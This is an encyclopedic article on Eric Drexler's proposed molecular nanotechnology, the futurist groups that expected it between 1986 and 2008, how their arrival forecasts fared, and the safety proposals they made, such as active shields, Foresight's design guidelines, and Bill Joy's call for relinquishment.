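# Anticipated nanotechnology and the early existential-risk community's turn to AI

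## Molecular nanotechnology and the groups that expected it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which very small machines would build products by guiding reactive molecules into position, with each atom placed as designed. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and for technical readers in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such machines, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can.

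From 1986 into the 2000s, a small circle of futurists expected molecular nanotechnology within decades, and some feared it would lead to human extinction. They founded institutes and wrote safety guidelines, and one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for building artificial intelligence before nanotechnology arrived. The technology did not arrive when they expected. The community that grew out of the circle now works mainly on AI.

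### Assemblers and mechanosynthesis

Drexler started from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could then build machinery "able to position reactive groups to atomic precision".

Five years later, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* laid out the route in stages. Engineers would first design proteins that fold predictably and serve as motors, bearings and arms. Because proteins fail when they dry out, freeze or get hot, engineers would use the protein machines mainly to build a second generation from tougher materials such as ceramic, metal or diamond. Some of these tougher machines, which Drexler named assemblers, would themselves build molecular structures.

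Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, compared an assembler to an industrial robot on a molecular scale. Drexler pictured a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a molecular tape, and conveyors bring in fuel and raw material. The arm picks up a tool loaded with a few reactive atoms, presses it against the unfinished product, leaves the atoms bonded there and goes back for another tool. An assembler with the right tape could help build more assemblers.

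Drexler wrote that such devices would build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", but later in the same book he wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Critics took the first statement to mean anything at all. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle point to the later passage in their 2004 survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

The chemistry that an assembler would carry out is called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary synthesis, chemists mix ingredients in a liquid, where the molecules collide at random. They steer the outcome by choosing ingredients and conditions that favour one reaction over its rivals, which gets harder as molecules get larger. Drexler gave the example of a chemist who wants to replace exactly one of the hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a lumpy molecule. A small molecule drifting in solution can seldom react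 selectively with that one atom. A machine can select the atom by position, gripping the large molecule and bringing the small one to the chosen spot. It can also push the molecules together, which supplies energy for reactions that would not otherwise go ahead.

Heat is the obvious difficulty. Atoms at room temperature vibrate constantly, so a floppy arm would wander and make bonds in the wrong place. In a 1991 account quoted at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Drexler made the arms short and thick to keep them stiff, and put the achievable error rate at one in a trillion operations. The best natural machinery he had cited in 1986, the DNA-copying apparatus of some cells, makes less than one error in a hundred billion operations, and only because it proofreads its work. Based on calculation, he was proposing a roughly tenfold improvement on biology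 in materials nobody had yet worked with in this way.

### The nanofactory

Drexler's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), turned the popular account into engineering analysis. His adviser was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who had also written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. The thesis was an early version of *Nanosystems*, which analyzes positional uncertainty, friction, radiation damage and the mechanics of individual bonds before covering whole manufacturing systems.

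The main design in *Nanosystems* is a factory. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism picks out the required ones and orients them. Belts and rollers then carry them past one another so that the same reaction happens repeatedly, building them up into blocks as large as a thousandth of a millimetre. Robot arms join these into bigger blocks, larger and slower arms join those, and after ten stages the factory delivers an object weighing about a kilogram and measuring some 20 centimetres across. Freitas and Merkle give the cycle time as roughly an hour.

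Drexler called this scheme convergent assembly. It needs few stages because each stage multiplies the number of parts. If robots built a car from a thousand pieces, and smaller robots built each of those from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on, ten levels would separate the car from its molecules.

People later called such a plant a nanofactory. Drexler had described his early replicator, the assembler of 1986, as floating in a bottle of chemicals and making copies of itself. In a nanofactory the machines stay bolted in place, each does one job, and none can reproduce alone. This difference mattered a good deal for the arguments about safety. The factory as a whole can still make another factory if it can make all of its own components. Since the design weighs about as much as the object it makes, a copy would take about an hour.

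Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review by a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, lists the performance figures that Drexler put at the front of *Nanosystems*. Among them are:

- placement of reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, which is less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond
- more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second in each device
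- assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours
- computers that carry out 10^16 instructions per second for each watt of power
- components with a tensile strength above 5 × 10^10 pascals, around a hundred times that of ordinary structural steel
- production systems that can double the stock of capital equipment in under 10,000 seconds

These are theoretical estimates of what mature machinery could do. The foundation's staff admitted that they did not fully understand the meaning or significance of many of the estimates.

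### What the word "nanotechnology" came to mean

In 1986 Drexler used "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably. The meaning of "nanotechnology" later broadened. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme set up in 2000, defines it as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where unusual physical effects make new applications possible. That definition includes the zinc oxide particles in a sunscreen and the carbon nanotubes that manufacturers add to battery electrodes and plastics.

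Such nanomaterials are passive. A nanotube may be extremely strong, but it cannot build another nanotube. Manufacturers make these materials in bulk, by growing them from hot vapour or precipitating them from solution, without controlling where each atom goes. Laboratory techniques that control structure finely also fall short of what Drexler meant. Researchers can fold DNA strands into chosen shapes, and IBM scientists spelled out their company's name with individual atoms, but neither method can be programmed to manufacture objects large enough to hold.

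Drexler and others adopted narrower names to distinguish molecular nanotechnology from other kinds of nanotechnology. "Molecular manufacturing" and "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM) both refer to making large products with atomic precision in programmable factories. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler regards his analysis of APM as better supported than the looser picture in *Engines of Creation*. The foundation's staff knew of arguments that molecular nanotechnology or APM could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other kinds of nanotechnology.

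### Why the copying speed mattered

Most of the hopes and fears came from the last figure on the *Nanosystems* list, the doubling time. If machinery can double itself every *T* seconds, a starting mass *M* grows to *M* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* seconds. If *T* is 10,000 seconds, one kilogram grows as follows.

| Doublings | Time elapsed | Mass of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 kilogram |
| 10 | 28 hours | 1 tonne |
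| 20 | 2.3 days | 1,000 tonnes |
| 30 | 3.5 days | 1 million tonnes |

At the one-hour cycle of Drexler's worked design, the same thirty doublings would take thirty hours. Ordinary industry is much slower. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that a modern industrial park or machine shop would take months to a year to reproduce itself, so twenty doublings, a millionfold expansion, would take between two and twenty years.

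The table accounts only for copying time. A million tonnes of machinery would also need at least a million tonnes of raw material, along with power, cooling and space, and growth would slow as soon as any of these ran short. Even so, a process running at a hundredth of the speed would grow from a kilogram to a million tonnes within a year.

Drexler made a similar calculation in 1986 for his floating replicator. He assumed that it contained a billion atoms and could place a million per second, so it would copy itself in a thousand seconds. In ten hours, the population would double thirty-six times, turning one replicator into more than 68 billion. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that the replicators would weigh a ton within a day. The calculation reached well beyond specialists. A 1987 editorial in the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! repeated it and remarked that "this sort of thing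 could get out of hand".

Optimists expected nanotechnology to more or less end the scarcity of capital. They thought a country or charity with one working nanofactory could have thousands within days, supplied with common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, and use them to make housing, medicine or spacecraft. Drexler expected machines small enough to enter living cells and repair them. But the same factories could make weapons, and a state that got them slightly before its rivals might gain a decisive military lead before anyone could respond. Drexler also described a scenario he named grey goo, in which self-replicating machines consume the biosphere. He wrote in *Engines of Creation* that with assemblers "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it", and readers who accepted the doubling time took both possibilities literally.

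### The groups

Drexler and Christine Peterson, with James Bennett, founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and prepare society for it. Many of its first members came from the L5 Society, which had campaigned for space colonies.

The Extropians were a looser and more exuberant group, mostly libertarian, who wanted to use technology to end ageing and every other human limit. Max More and Tom Bell launched their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. From the early 1990s, members argued at length on an email list about nanotechnology, machine intelligence, digital money and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival.

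Extropianism was one branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to make transhumanism more academic.

Yudkowsky, a frequent writer on the Extropians' list, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to build a seed AI, a program that would begin below human level and improve itself until it surpassed humans. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

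Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder started the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study the dangers of molecular manufacturing and the policies that might contain them. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, and its researchers worked on threats to humanity's long-term future until it closed in 2024.

Many of the same people appear throughout this history. Drexler later became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, where, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, his research turned to the risks of AI. Phoenix wrote a paper with Drexler and, with Treder, wrote the nanotechnology chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The economist Robin Hanson, another veteran of the Extropians' list and later an associate of the Oxford institute, called Drexler one of his heroes in Overcoming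 Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* and thought *Nanosystems* was Drexler's best book. The Open Philanthropy review discloses that Nick Beckstead, who prepared it, had worked with Drexler at Oxford. Drexler and Phoenix were two of its five main interviewees.

Some of this was unavoidable, because so few people worked on the subject. The Foresight Institute took in about $814,000 in 2013, while the federal nanotechnology programme, which had no focused effort on APM, had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015. Agreement among these groups is still weaker evidence than their number suggests, since many of their members had read the same two books by the same author.

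### Existential risk

The circle worried about extinction for years before it had a standard term for such risks. In 1986 Drexler wrote that waiting to see whether assemblers worked might "end life on Earth". The term "existential risk" entered use with Bostrom's 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

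The second half of the definition includes disasters that people survive. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. "Global catastrophic risk", the term Bostrom and Ćirković chose for their 2008 book, is wider and covers that war too.

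## When nanotechnology was expected, and on what grounds

Between 1986 and 2008, Drexler and his readers predicted many dates for the arrival of molecular nanotechnology, most of them between 2007 and 2025. By late 2026, nobody was known to have built an assembler or a nanofactory, so unconditional forecasts are easy to score. Some forecasters predicted only what would happen if somebody funded a large research programme. Those forecasts are harder to score because nobody is known to have funded one.

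### Drexler's own dates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed *Engines of Creation* soon after it appeared. He wrote that Drexler expected the developments described in the book in less than fifty years, which Moravec agreed with. That would mean by about 2036. A later MIT Technology Review article, which described *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*, reported that Drexler predicted all this would happen "in a few decades".

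Drexler gave a shorter figure at a Senate hearing in 1992. Senator Al Gore asked him what advances he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology received the kind of federal and private support that biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery behaves, but not how fast a research programme would get past a long series of obstacles. He then gave his usual reply, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. That would be 2007, assuming generous funding, though Drexler did not say that he expected it.

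A year later he gave *Wired* magazine a date that was not conditional on funding. "Trends in miniaturization point to remarkable results around 2015", he wrote, in a passage recorded in Elon University's predictions database. He predicted that devices would shrink to molecular size and that a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket.

### Firmer dates after 1999

Yudkowsky's best-known date, 2010, comes from *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), where it is the target for finishing a seed AI. He called it the "probable deadline" for building AI before more destructive technologies, chiefly nanotechnology. In the same passage he wrote that progress in both fields might equally well be slower, but that nobody could count on having until 2020. The date was therefore more a safety margin for planning than a forecast of when nanotechnology would arrive.

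His other statements from the period vary in confidence. In *Major Technologies*, a message of January 1999, he described nanotechnology as a wild card that "could stay unplayed or enter the game at any time". Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, quotes him from the same year as giving a better than 70% chance that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015. That quotation is second-hand and much firmer than the passage in the *Plan*.

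The most confident dates came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Phoenix, its director of research, wrote in the FAS Public Interest Report (2003), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, that he had "very little doubt" somebody would develop molecular manufacturing within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. In an early statement, the center itself went further, saying the technology might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020.

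In a press release announcing a new paper on 31 March 2005, the center said that molecular manufacturing "may not be as distant as many believe" (Treder 2005, *Molecular Manufacturing*). In April it made a stronger claim on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), in response to a prediction that superhuman AI was less than ten years away. The center said it was not expert in AI but was expert in advanced nanotechnology, so it felt "safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years.

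The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, published a similar range in Anissimov's undated essay *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*. Anissimov wrote that people would know enough to build a desktop nanofactory by 2020, and potentially as early as 2010. His worked example of how quickly nanofactories could copy themselves begins with one finished on 1 January 2020.

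Others in and around the circle gave vaguer timelines. The charter for a 2003 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives described Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute as working on a "Next Industrial Revolution" that would arrive in the next few decades. *All About Bootstrapping* (Rawstern, 2003), an interview with Phoenix, included an estimate that a nanofactory was likely within the lifetimes of people then in their fifties.

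In the table, "missed" means that the last date offered has passed without the technology, and "untested" means that nobody met the forecaster's condition.

| Forecaster | Stated | Date or range | Confidence | Condition | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as Moravec reported him | c. 1986 | Under fifty years, so by about 2036 | An estimate | None reported | Open |
| Drexler, to the Senate | 1992 | Fifteen years, so about 2007 | "Would not be surprising" | Support like that given to biotechnology | Untested |
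| Drexler, in the Elon University database | 1993 | Around 2015 | Trends "point to" it | None | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2010, as a deadline for AI to arrive first | "Probable deadline"; slower progress equally possible | None | No nanotechnology by 2010 or 2020 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, as Treder restated it | c. 2003 | 2010, 2015, 2020 | Might, likely, almost certainly | None | Missed |
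| Phoenix, in the FAS Public Interest Report | 2003 | Perhaps 2013; within three decades, so by 2033 | "Very little doubt" about the later date | None | 2013 missed; 2033 open |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, on the IEET site | 2005 | Within ten years, so by 2015 | Likely | None | Missed |
| Anissimov | Undated | Enough knowledge to build one by 2020, potentially by 2010 | "Will" | None | Missed |
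| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, as Treder revised it | 2008 | 2010–2015, 2015–2020, 2020–2025 | Might, more plausibly, almost certainly | None | Missed |

All nine unconditional forecasts of the technology whose date ranges have passed were too early. The errors are not all independent, since four of the rows come from Phoenix, Treder and their center, and three from Drexler. The two forecasts whose ranges have not yet passed are the only ones that allowed thirty years or more.

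The dates in the last row replaced the center's original ones. *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008), a review of the center's first five years, postponed the original dates by about five years. In 2003 the "likely" date was twelve years away. In 2008 the corresponding range was seven to twelve years away, so its latest date was as far off as the "likely" date had been in 2003.

Treder thought his side had nearly won the argument that nanofactories were feasible, but he wrote that there is "a huge difference" between saying that they will come someday and saying that they will come soon. The center had asked policymakers for immediate action, and he acknowledged that people might regard its other positions as only of academic interest unless it could show that the matter was urgent. A group in that position has a reason to scrutinise a late date harder than an early one, even if its dates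 are honest.

### Four ways of arriving at a date

#### Extrapolating the size of components

Drexler based his 1993 date on miniaturisation. Engineers had been shrinking electronic components steadily for decades, and if the trend continued, components would eventually reach the size of a molecule.

The date when the trend line reaches atomic width depends heavily on its slope. The most advanced chips of 1995 had features about 350 nanometres wide. Getting from there to 0.3 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, takes about ten halvings. If the width halves every three years, the line gets there in about 2026. At four years per halving it gets there in about 2036, and at five years in about 2046. A central estimate from the historical data is around 2035.

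A larger problem is that the line tracks the size of components, which chipmakers reduced without using anything like an assembler. They form features by projecting patterns of light on to silicon and etching the result, and by 2015 they were selling transistors with parts less than ten nanometres wide. The trend can show when manufacturers might want atomic precision, but not when somebody will have a programmable machine that supplies it, because the trend comes from a different process.

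#### Counting the enabling tools

Other forecasters pointed to laboratory instruments, especially the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very sharp tip across a surface and can shift single atoms. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of Drexler and Peterson's popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991), recounts the milestones. In January 1988 an IBM group reported in *Nature* that it had used an electrical pulse to pin an organic molecule to a chosen place on a surface, and could afterwards alter or remove it. In April 1990 another group at the same laboratory spelled out "IBM" with thirty-five xenon atoms.

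The chapter also describes the limits of these results. The first group could not control exactly where its molecules went or which way they faced. The second group put atoms exactly where it wanted, but they stayed there only near absolute zero, because no stable chemical bonds held them. Nobody had yet achieved precision and stability together. The process was also too slow, since a single tip adding one piece per second could not finish even a pinhead, which contains more atoms than there have been seconds since the Earth formed.

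By 2000 this kind of evidence had led to claims about the pace of progress. Forrest (2000) wrote in *Molecular Manufacturing Development and Technology Planning* that research on molecular manufacturing and its enabling technologies was "proceeding at an accelerating pace". Phoenix (2003) listed new structural chemicals, better imaging, new fabrication methods and faster computers for simulating reactions, and concluded that building an assembler would rapidly become easier.

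The advances were real and made the problem easier, but a list of them gives little indication of how much work remains. To predict a date, a forecaster needs a list of the remaining steps and some idea of how long each will take. Drexler told Gore he did not know how to do this calculation. The scientists doing the work also tended to promise less than others later inferred from it. William DeGrado, a protein chemist at Du Pont whom the Foresight Institute chapter quotes at length, said that his field would make it possible within five to ten years "to think about designing molecular devices".

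#### From "physics permits it" to "it is near"

Drexler argues in his technical work that molecular manufacturing breaks no physical law. That claim is disputed, but even a complete proof of it would show only that the machines are possible, not whether they would be built by 2020 or by 2300.

Several writers conflated the question of whether nanotechnology was feasible with the question of when it would arrive. Anissimov wrote that the arguments for feasibility were well documented and that it was "not a question of if, but when", a few lines after giving 2010 to 2020 as the arrival date. In the center's 2005 statement, its staff similarly wrote that the more they refined the basic theory, the clearer it became that little time remained. Refining the theory of a finished machine is useful, but it doesn't bring the machine any closer to being built.

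MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an article sympathetic to molecular manufacturing, is a better guide to the gap. It offers theoretical and computer models as assurance that the technology is possible, and compares the situation with early computing. Inventors knew the basic idea of the electrical relay in the 1820s, and a few years later others understood how a mechanical computer could follow a stored program. Nobody built computers from relays until much later, because nobody had a good theory of computation. The article uses the comparison to show why theory matters, but the comparison also shows that a device can remain unbuilt for over a century after its parts and principle are known, since the first relay computers date from around 1940.

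#### Assuming that usefulness would attract the money

Phoenix gave the fullest version of this argument in 2003. He called the development of molecular manufacturing apparently inevitable because it would be so useful that militaries would pursue it even if the public kept it out of consumer goods, and because the cost of developing it was falling. He estimated that a successful programme in 2003 might need billions of dollars and several years, but that a decade later one might need only $100 million, which many companies and countries could afford.

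Large sums went to things called nanotechnology. Creative Loafing (2002), a weekly newspaper, reported that President George W. Bush had asked for a 17% increase for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, to $710 million for 2003. Drexler's version of the subject received very little by comparison. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix put spending on atomically precise manufacturing at about $1 million a year, barring any secret project. By his 2003 estimate, a programme should by then have been within reach of many companies, but none was known to have started one.

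The argument overlooks who would profit and when. A finished nanofactory would be worth an enormous amount, but someone has to fund the early stages first, and Drexler himself did not expect much from those. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he described a first-generation device that would build with biological molecules in solution, and said its early versions would probably matter less than ordinary work in synthetic biology. The scientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy (2014) that governments have incentives to fund solutions to short-term problems. As a result, he said, design-driven nanotechnology advanced almost at random, through scattered achievements rather than a systematic programme planned backwards from a final goal.

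### Forecasts that depended on a research programme

The assumption about money matters so much because it turns one kind of forecast into another. A conditional forecast gives the chance that nanotechnology arrives by some date if a large programme goes ahead. An unconditional forecast gives the chance that it arrives by that date, whatever happens. Writing *N* for the arrival of nanotechnology by the date and *F* for a funded programme, the two are related as follows:

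P(*N*) = P(*N* given *F*) × P(*F*) + P(*N* given no *F*) × P(no *F*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-run programme would have a 60% chance of success within fifteen years, that the chance of anyone funding it is 10%, and that without it the chance of success is 1%. The unconditional probability of success is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 7%. Someone who believes these figures can truthfully say "probably within fifteen years, if it is funded", but without the condition about funding they would be claiming something they think is very unlikely.

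In his 1992 testimony, Drexler accepted Gore's premise about funding and said that fifteen years would not be surprising for large-scale applications. Ten years later, *Creative Loafing* left out both the premise and the hedge. It reported that Drexler had "predicted" in 1992 that large-scale applications would arrive by 2007, and added that this was only five years away. That forecast was wrong, but Drexler's actual statement, which depended on the funding, has never been tested.

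Phoenix's 2003 article also made an unconditional forecast, but with a more defensible argument. He argued that somebody was bound to meet the condition, which amounts to setting P(*F*) close to one. The programme never began, so the ten-year date would have failed even if his technical estimate had been sound.

By 2014 he was stating the condition again. He told GiveWell that a secret government effort modelled on the Manhattan Project might take as few as ten years from its start. He also thought that a well-planned public project run by hobbyists and academics had a reasonable chance of building cubic-micron objects with atomic precision in five years, though it would lack the resources and coordination to produce a nanofactory soon. Freitas made a similar claim in a *Guardian* article reported by the Foresight Institute, where he expected that developers could produce nanofactories in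 twenty years for about a billion dollars.

Drexler's position in January 2015 is the clearest of all because he gave both an unconditional and a conditional forecast. He did not expect nanofactories within ten years, but he thought a well-organised, properly focused research effort could possibly achieve them in that time. He thought this effort would need a multidisciplinary style of engineering that small laboratories lack. The ten years ended in January 2025 without nanofactories, so his unconditional forecast was correct. The conditional forecast remains untested because no one has made the research effort he described.

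Conditional forecasts have the drawback that they may never be tested. "Ten years from the start of a crash programme" was as safe from refutation in 2024 as in 2014, and will remain so until somebody starts one. A funder can use such a claim to judge what money might buy. But it is of little use to somebody deciding how soon to prepare for the danger without an estimate of P(*F*), which the forecasters of this period seldom gave.

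### Contemporaries who gave later dates or none

Few specialists outside the circle named a year. The *New York Times* reviewer of *Engines of Creation* thought it would be a long time before scientists got nanotechnology working, and noted that evolution had needed about two billion years to get from the first cells to anything as complicated as a nerve. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, thought the hard question was how to make the devices. He answered "Maybe" to the question of whether they would work if somebody made them.

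The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, produced the most careful outside assessment of the 1990s. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) took the possibility seriously and described benefits, risks and policy options. They reported that scientists and policymakers disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing might be viable in the foreseeable future. They declined to draw up a definitive road map because the field was too immature for a credible one, and wrote that much basic and applied research was needed before anyone could realistically judge the more distant ideas. They recommended an objective study of feasibility, partly so that a foreign rival would not surprise the United States.

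Journalists often noticed the gap between what had been designed and what laboratories had achieved. Platt (1993) opened the *Wired* article *Nanotech: Engines of Hyperbole?* with a robot arm of about four million atoms that Drexler and Merkle were designing but that had not been built. Four years later, Pescovitz wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that practical applications remained scarce.

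A list of dated forecasts leaves out most of these people, because people who think a question is premature do not answer it with a year. Averaging the dates in the table would make the opinion of a few enthusiasts, several of whom worked together, look like the judgement of a field.

In 2008, Treder described the wider scientific community's view as having moved from "never" to "maybe by the end of the century", then to "not until at least 2050", and then to "perhaps around 2030 or so". He took this as a sign that mainstream scientists were coming round to the center's position. He cited no survey and named no scientist for any of the four estimates, and the last was still ten to fifteen years later than the period in which his own group thought nanofactories plausible.

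## Risk work organised around nanotechnology, 1986–2008

People who expected nanofactories within a decade or two had to decide what to do before the first one started up. Between 1986 and 2008 they described the dangers, argued about which was worst, and proposed defences, design rules, a ban and an international authority. Some, but not all, of these proposals made sense only if the machines were coming soon.

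### From runaway replicators to arms races

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler worried about both accidents and misuse by governments. The accident he described was grey goo, in which tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He also warned that a state with assemblers could build a new arsenal very quickly. If it had advanced automation as well, it would no longer need its citizens' labour and would have less reason to treat them well.

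In a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler and Peterson described a nanotechnology arms race in detail. Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government laboratory and keeps its methods quiet, but Europe and the United States soon follow. The great powers have been at peace for years, and none is especially hostile. But military strategists running war games keep finding ways for the country with the best technology to strike first in safety. Defences against the new weapons seem "possible in principle, but not in time", while the leader's defences against older weapons look excellent. The story ends with negotiators still trying to keep up with the weapons programmes.

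Accidental grey goo came to look less likely as proposed designs shifted from the free-floating replicators of 1986 to nanofactories with fixed machinery. In a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturing did not require self-replicating assemblers, which would be inefficient and complicated. The Foresight Institute adopted this argument in its safety guidelines that year and added that a machine taken out of such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

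Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that to make grey goo, somebody would have to shrink a nanofactory until it could move about, and give it a mobile feedstock processor, a small efficient computer and a way to harvest materials. The result would also have to be too small to clean up easily. This would serve no practical purpose, but Phoenix thought that somebody would probably try it eventually, so he kept deliberate replicators on his list of dangers, well below weapons.

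An ordinary nanofactory could make weapons without any of these additions, and armies would want them. Phoenix's examples included mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance. He was most concerned about speed, because nanofactories could multiply the weapons exponentially and designers could build and test each new version immediately. Rivals who expected a small lead to become decisive might attack first, or impose intrusive surveillance to stop another country developing the technology. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side judging what the other could do after a first strike, and Phoenix thought that nanofactory weapons would change too fast for such judgements to be reliable.

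His ranking depends partly on his view that attack would be much easier than defence. He based that view on the scale, quantity and variety of the possible weapons. Nobody could test the view, and he suggested that a funder convene experts to check his analysis.

In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix put an arms race leading to global war at the top of their list of dangers, followed by severe economic and social disruption, worldwide oppressive government, environmental damage and radically enhanced intelligences. They did not mention grey goo by name. The promised abundance was itself an economic danger, because households that could make most goods from cheap chemicals would stop buying them. Cheap manufacturing could also supply a government with enough tiny sensors to watch everyone.

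### Active shields and a democratic lead

Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that stopping research would not work, because countries that gave it up would leave the technology to those that carried on. He wanted the leading democracies to develop assemblers first, cooperate with one another, and use their lead to build defences before anyone caught up.

He called these defences active shields. Nanomachines spread through the environment would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Until the shield was ready, researchers would experiment with assemblers only inside sealed laboratories designed to destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Everyone else would use limited assemblers that could not replicate freely.

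A shield like this would have to be everywhere, act faster than people could supervise it and distinguish dangerous machines from harmless ones. The novelist who wrote *Nano* called the concept "seemingly suicidal" in Nanotechnology Now (2004), although he admitted that he had struggled to find an alternative. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), Jacobstein supported research on such defences but conceded that skilled attackers could turn a shield against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease. He thought defenders would need several layers of security and would have to keep improving them.

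Building an active shield required the same kind of machinery the shield was meant to guard against. Drexler's 1986 plan therefore gave the democracies little to do except get ahead in developing that machinery, which mattered only if there was a race that somebody might soon win. The idea of a distributed defence has outlasted the early forecasts. Foresight Institute's much later *Defend Against Physical Threats*, which also discusses biotechnology and robotics, has "Multipolar Active Shields" in its title.

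### Rules for designers

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules. The participants included Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and Neil Jacobstein. Their precedent was the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily.

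Jacobstein rewrote the rules in 2004 as three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users gave themselves between zero and five points for each rule. The main technical rules were:

- Build manufacturing systems without self-replicating machines, and use replicators only in approved and controlled circumstances.
- Make any replicator depend on something that it can get only if people supply it, such as outside instructions, a special component or an exotic energy source.
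- Store a replicator's design in a code that any copying error will scramble.
- Encrypt the instructions for manufacturing devices, and keep records that allow investigators to trace their use.

The coding rule was meant to prevent evolution. Natural selection requires copies that differ slightly from the original and still work. If one wrong digit ruins the whole blueprint, no mutant can work, so none can spread. A replicator without stored instructions is even easier to control, because it stops when someone switches off the transmitter directing it.

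For governments, the Foresight Institute recommended insurance discounts for companies that complied and limits on access to research funds, designs and software for those that did not. It did not endorse any treaty. The institute regarded molecular nanotechnology as a means of production with some military uses, closer to chemistry than to chemical weapons. It also warned that a ban obeyed by 99.99% of developers would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01%.

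These rules mainly addressed accidents by well-meaning designers, but their authors had come to see deliberate misuse as the greater danger. Jacobstein wrote in the 2006 version that the primary risks "concern what is manufactured, not the manufacturing infrastructure itself". He also acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines.

The organisers had hoped that research sponsors would adopt the rules, but Jacobstein reported that explicit talk of long-term risks and regulation made acceptance difficult. The comparison with recombinant DNA was also imperfect, because biologists in the 1970s were already splicing genes and their rules changed how they worked. No nanotechnology laboratory was close to building a replicator, and a company making sunscreen particles could have obeyed the replicator rules without changing anything. The engineering principles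 would be sound even without a replicator industry, but there was not yet anything for the scorecards, inspections and insurance discounts to apply to.

### Joy's call to give the technology up

The workshop's participants were still debating whether to publish their rules widely when *Wired* printed "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. Its author, Bill Joy, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and because a small group might misuse them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He thought assemblers were likely within about twenty years. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop pursuing the kinds of knowledge too dangerous to have.

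Joy's reputation gave the subject a much larger audience. According to Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, including work on ordinary nanomaterials, until safety questions were resolved.

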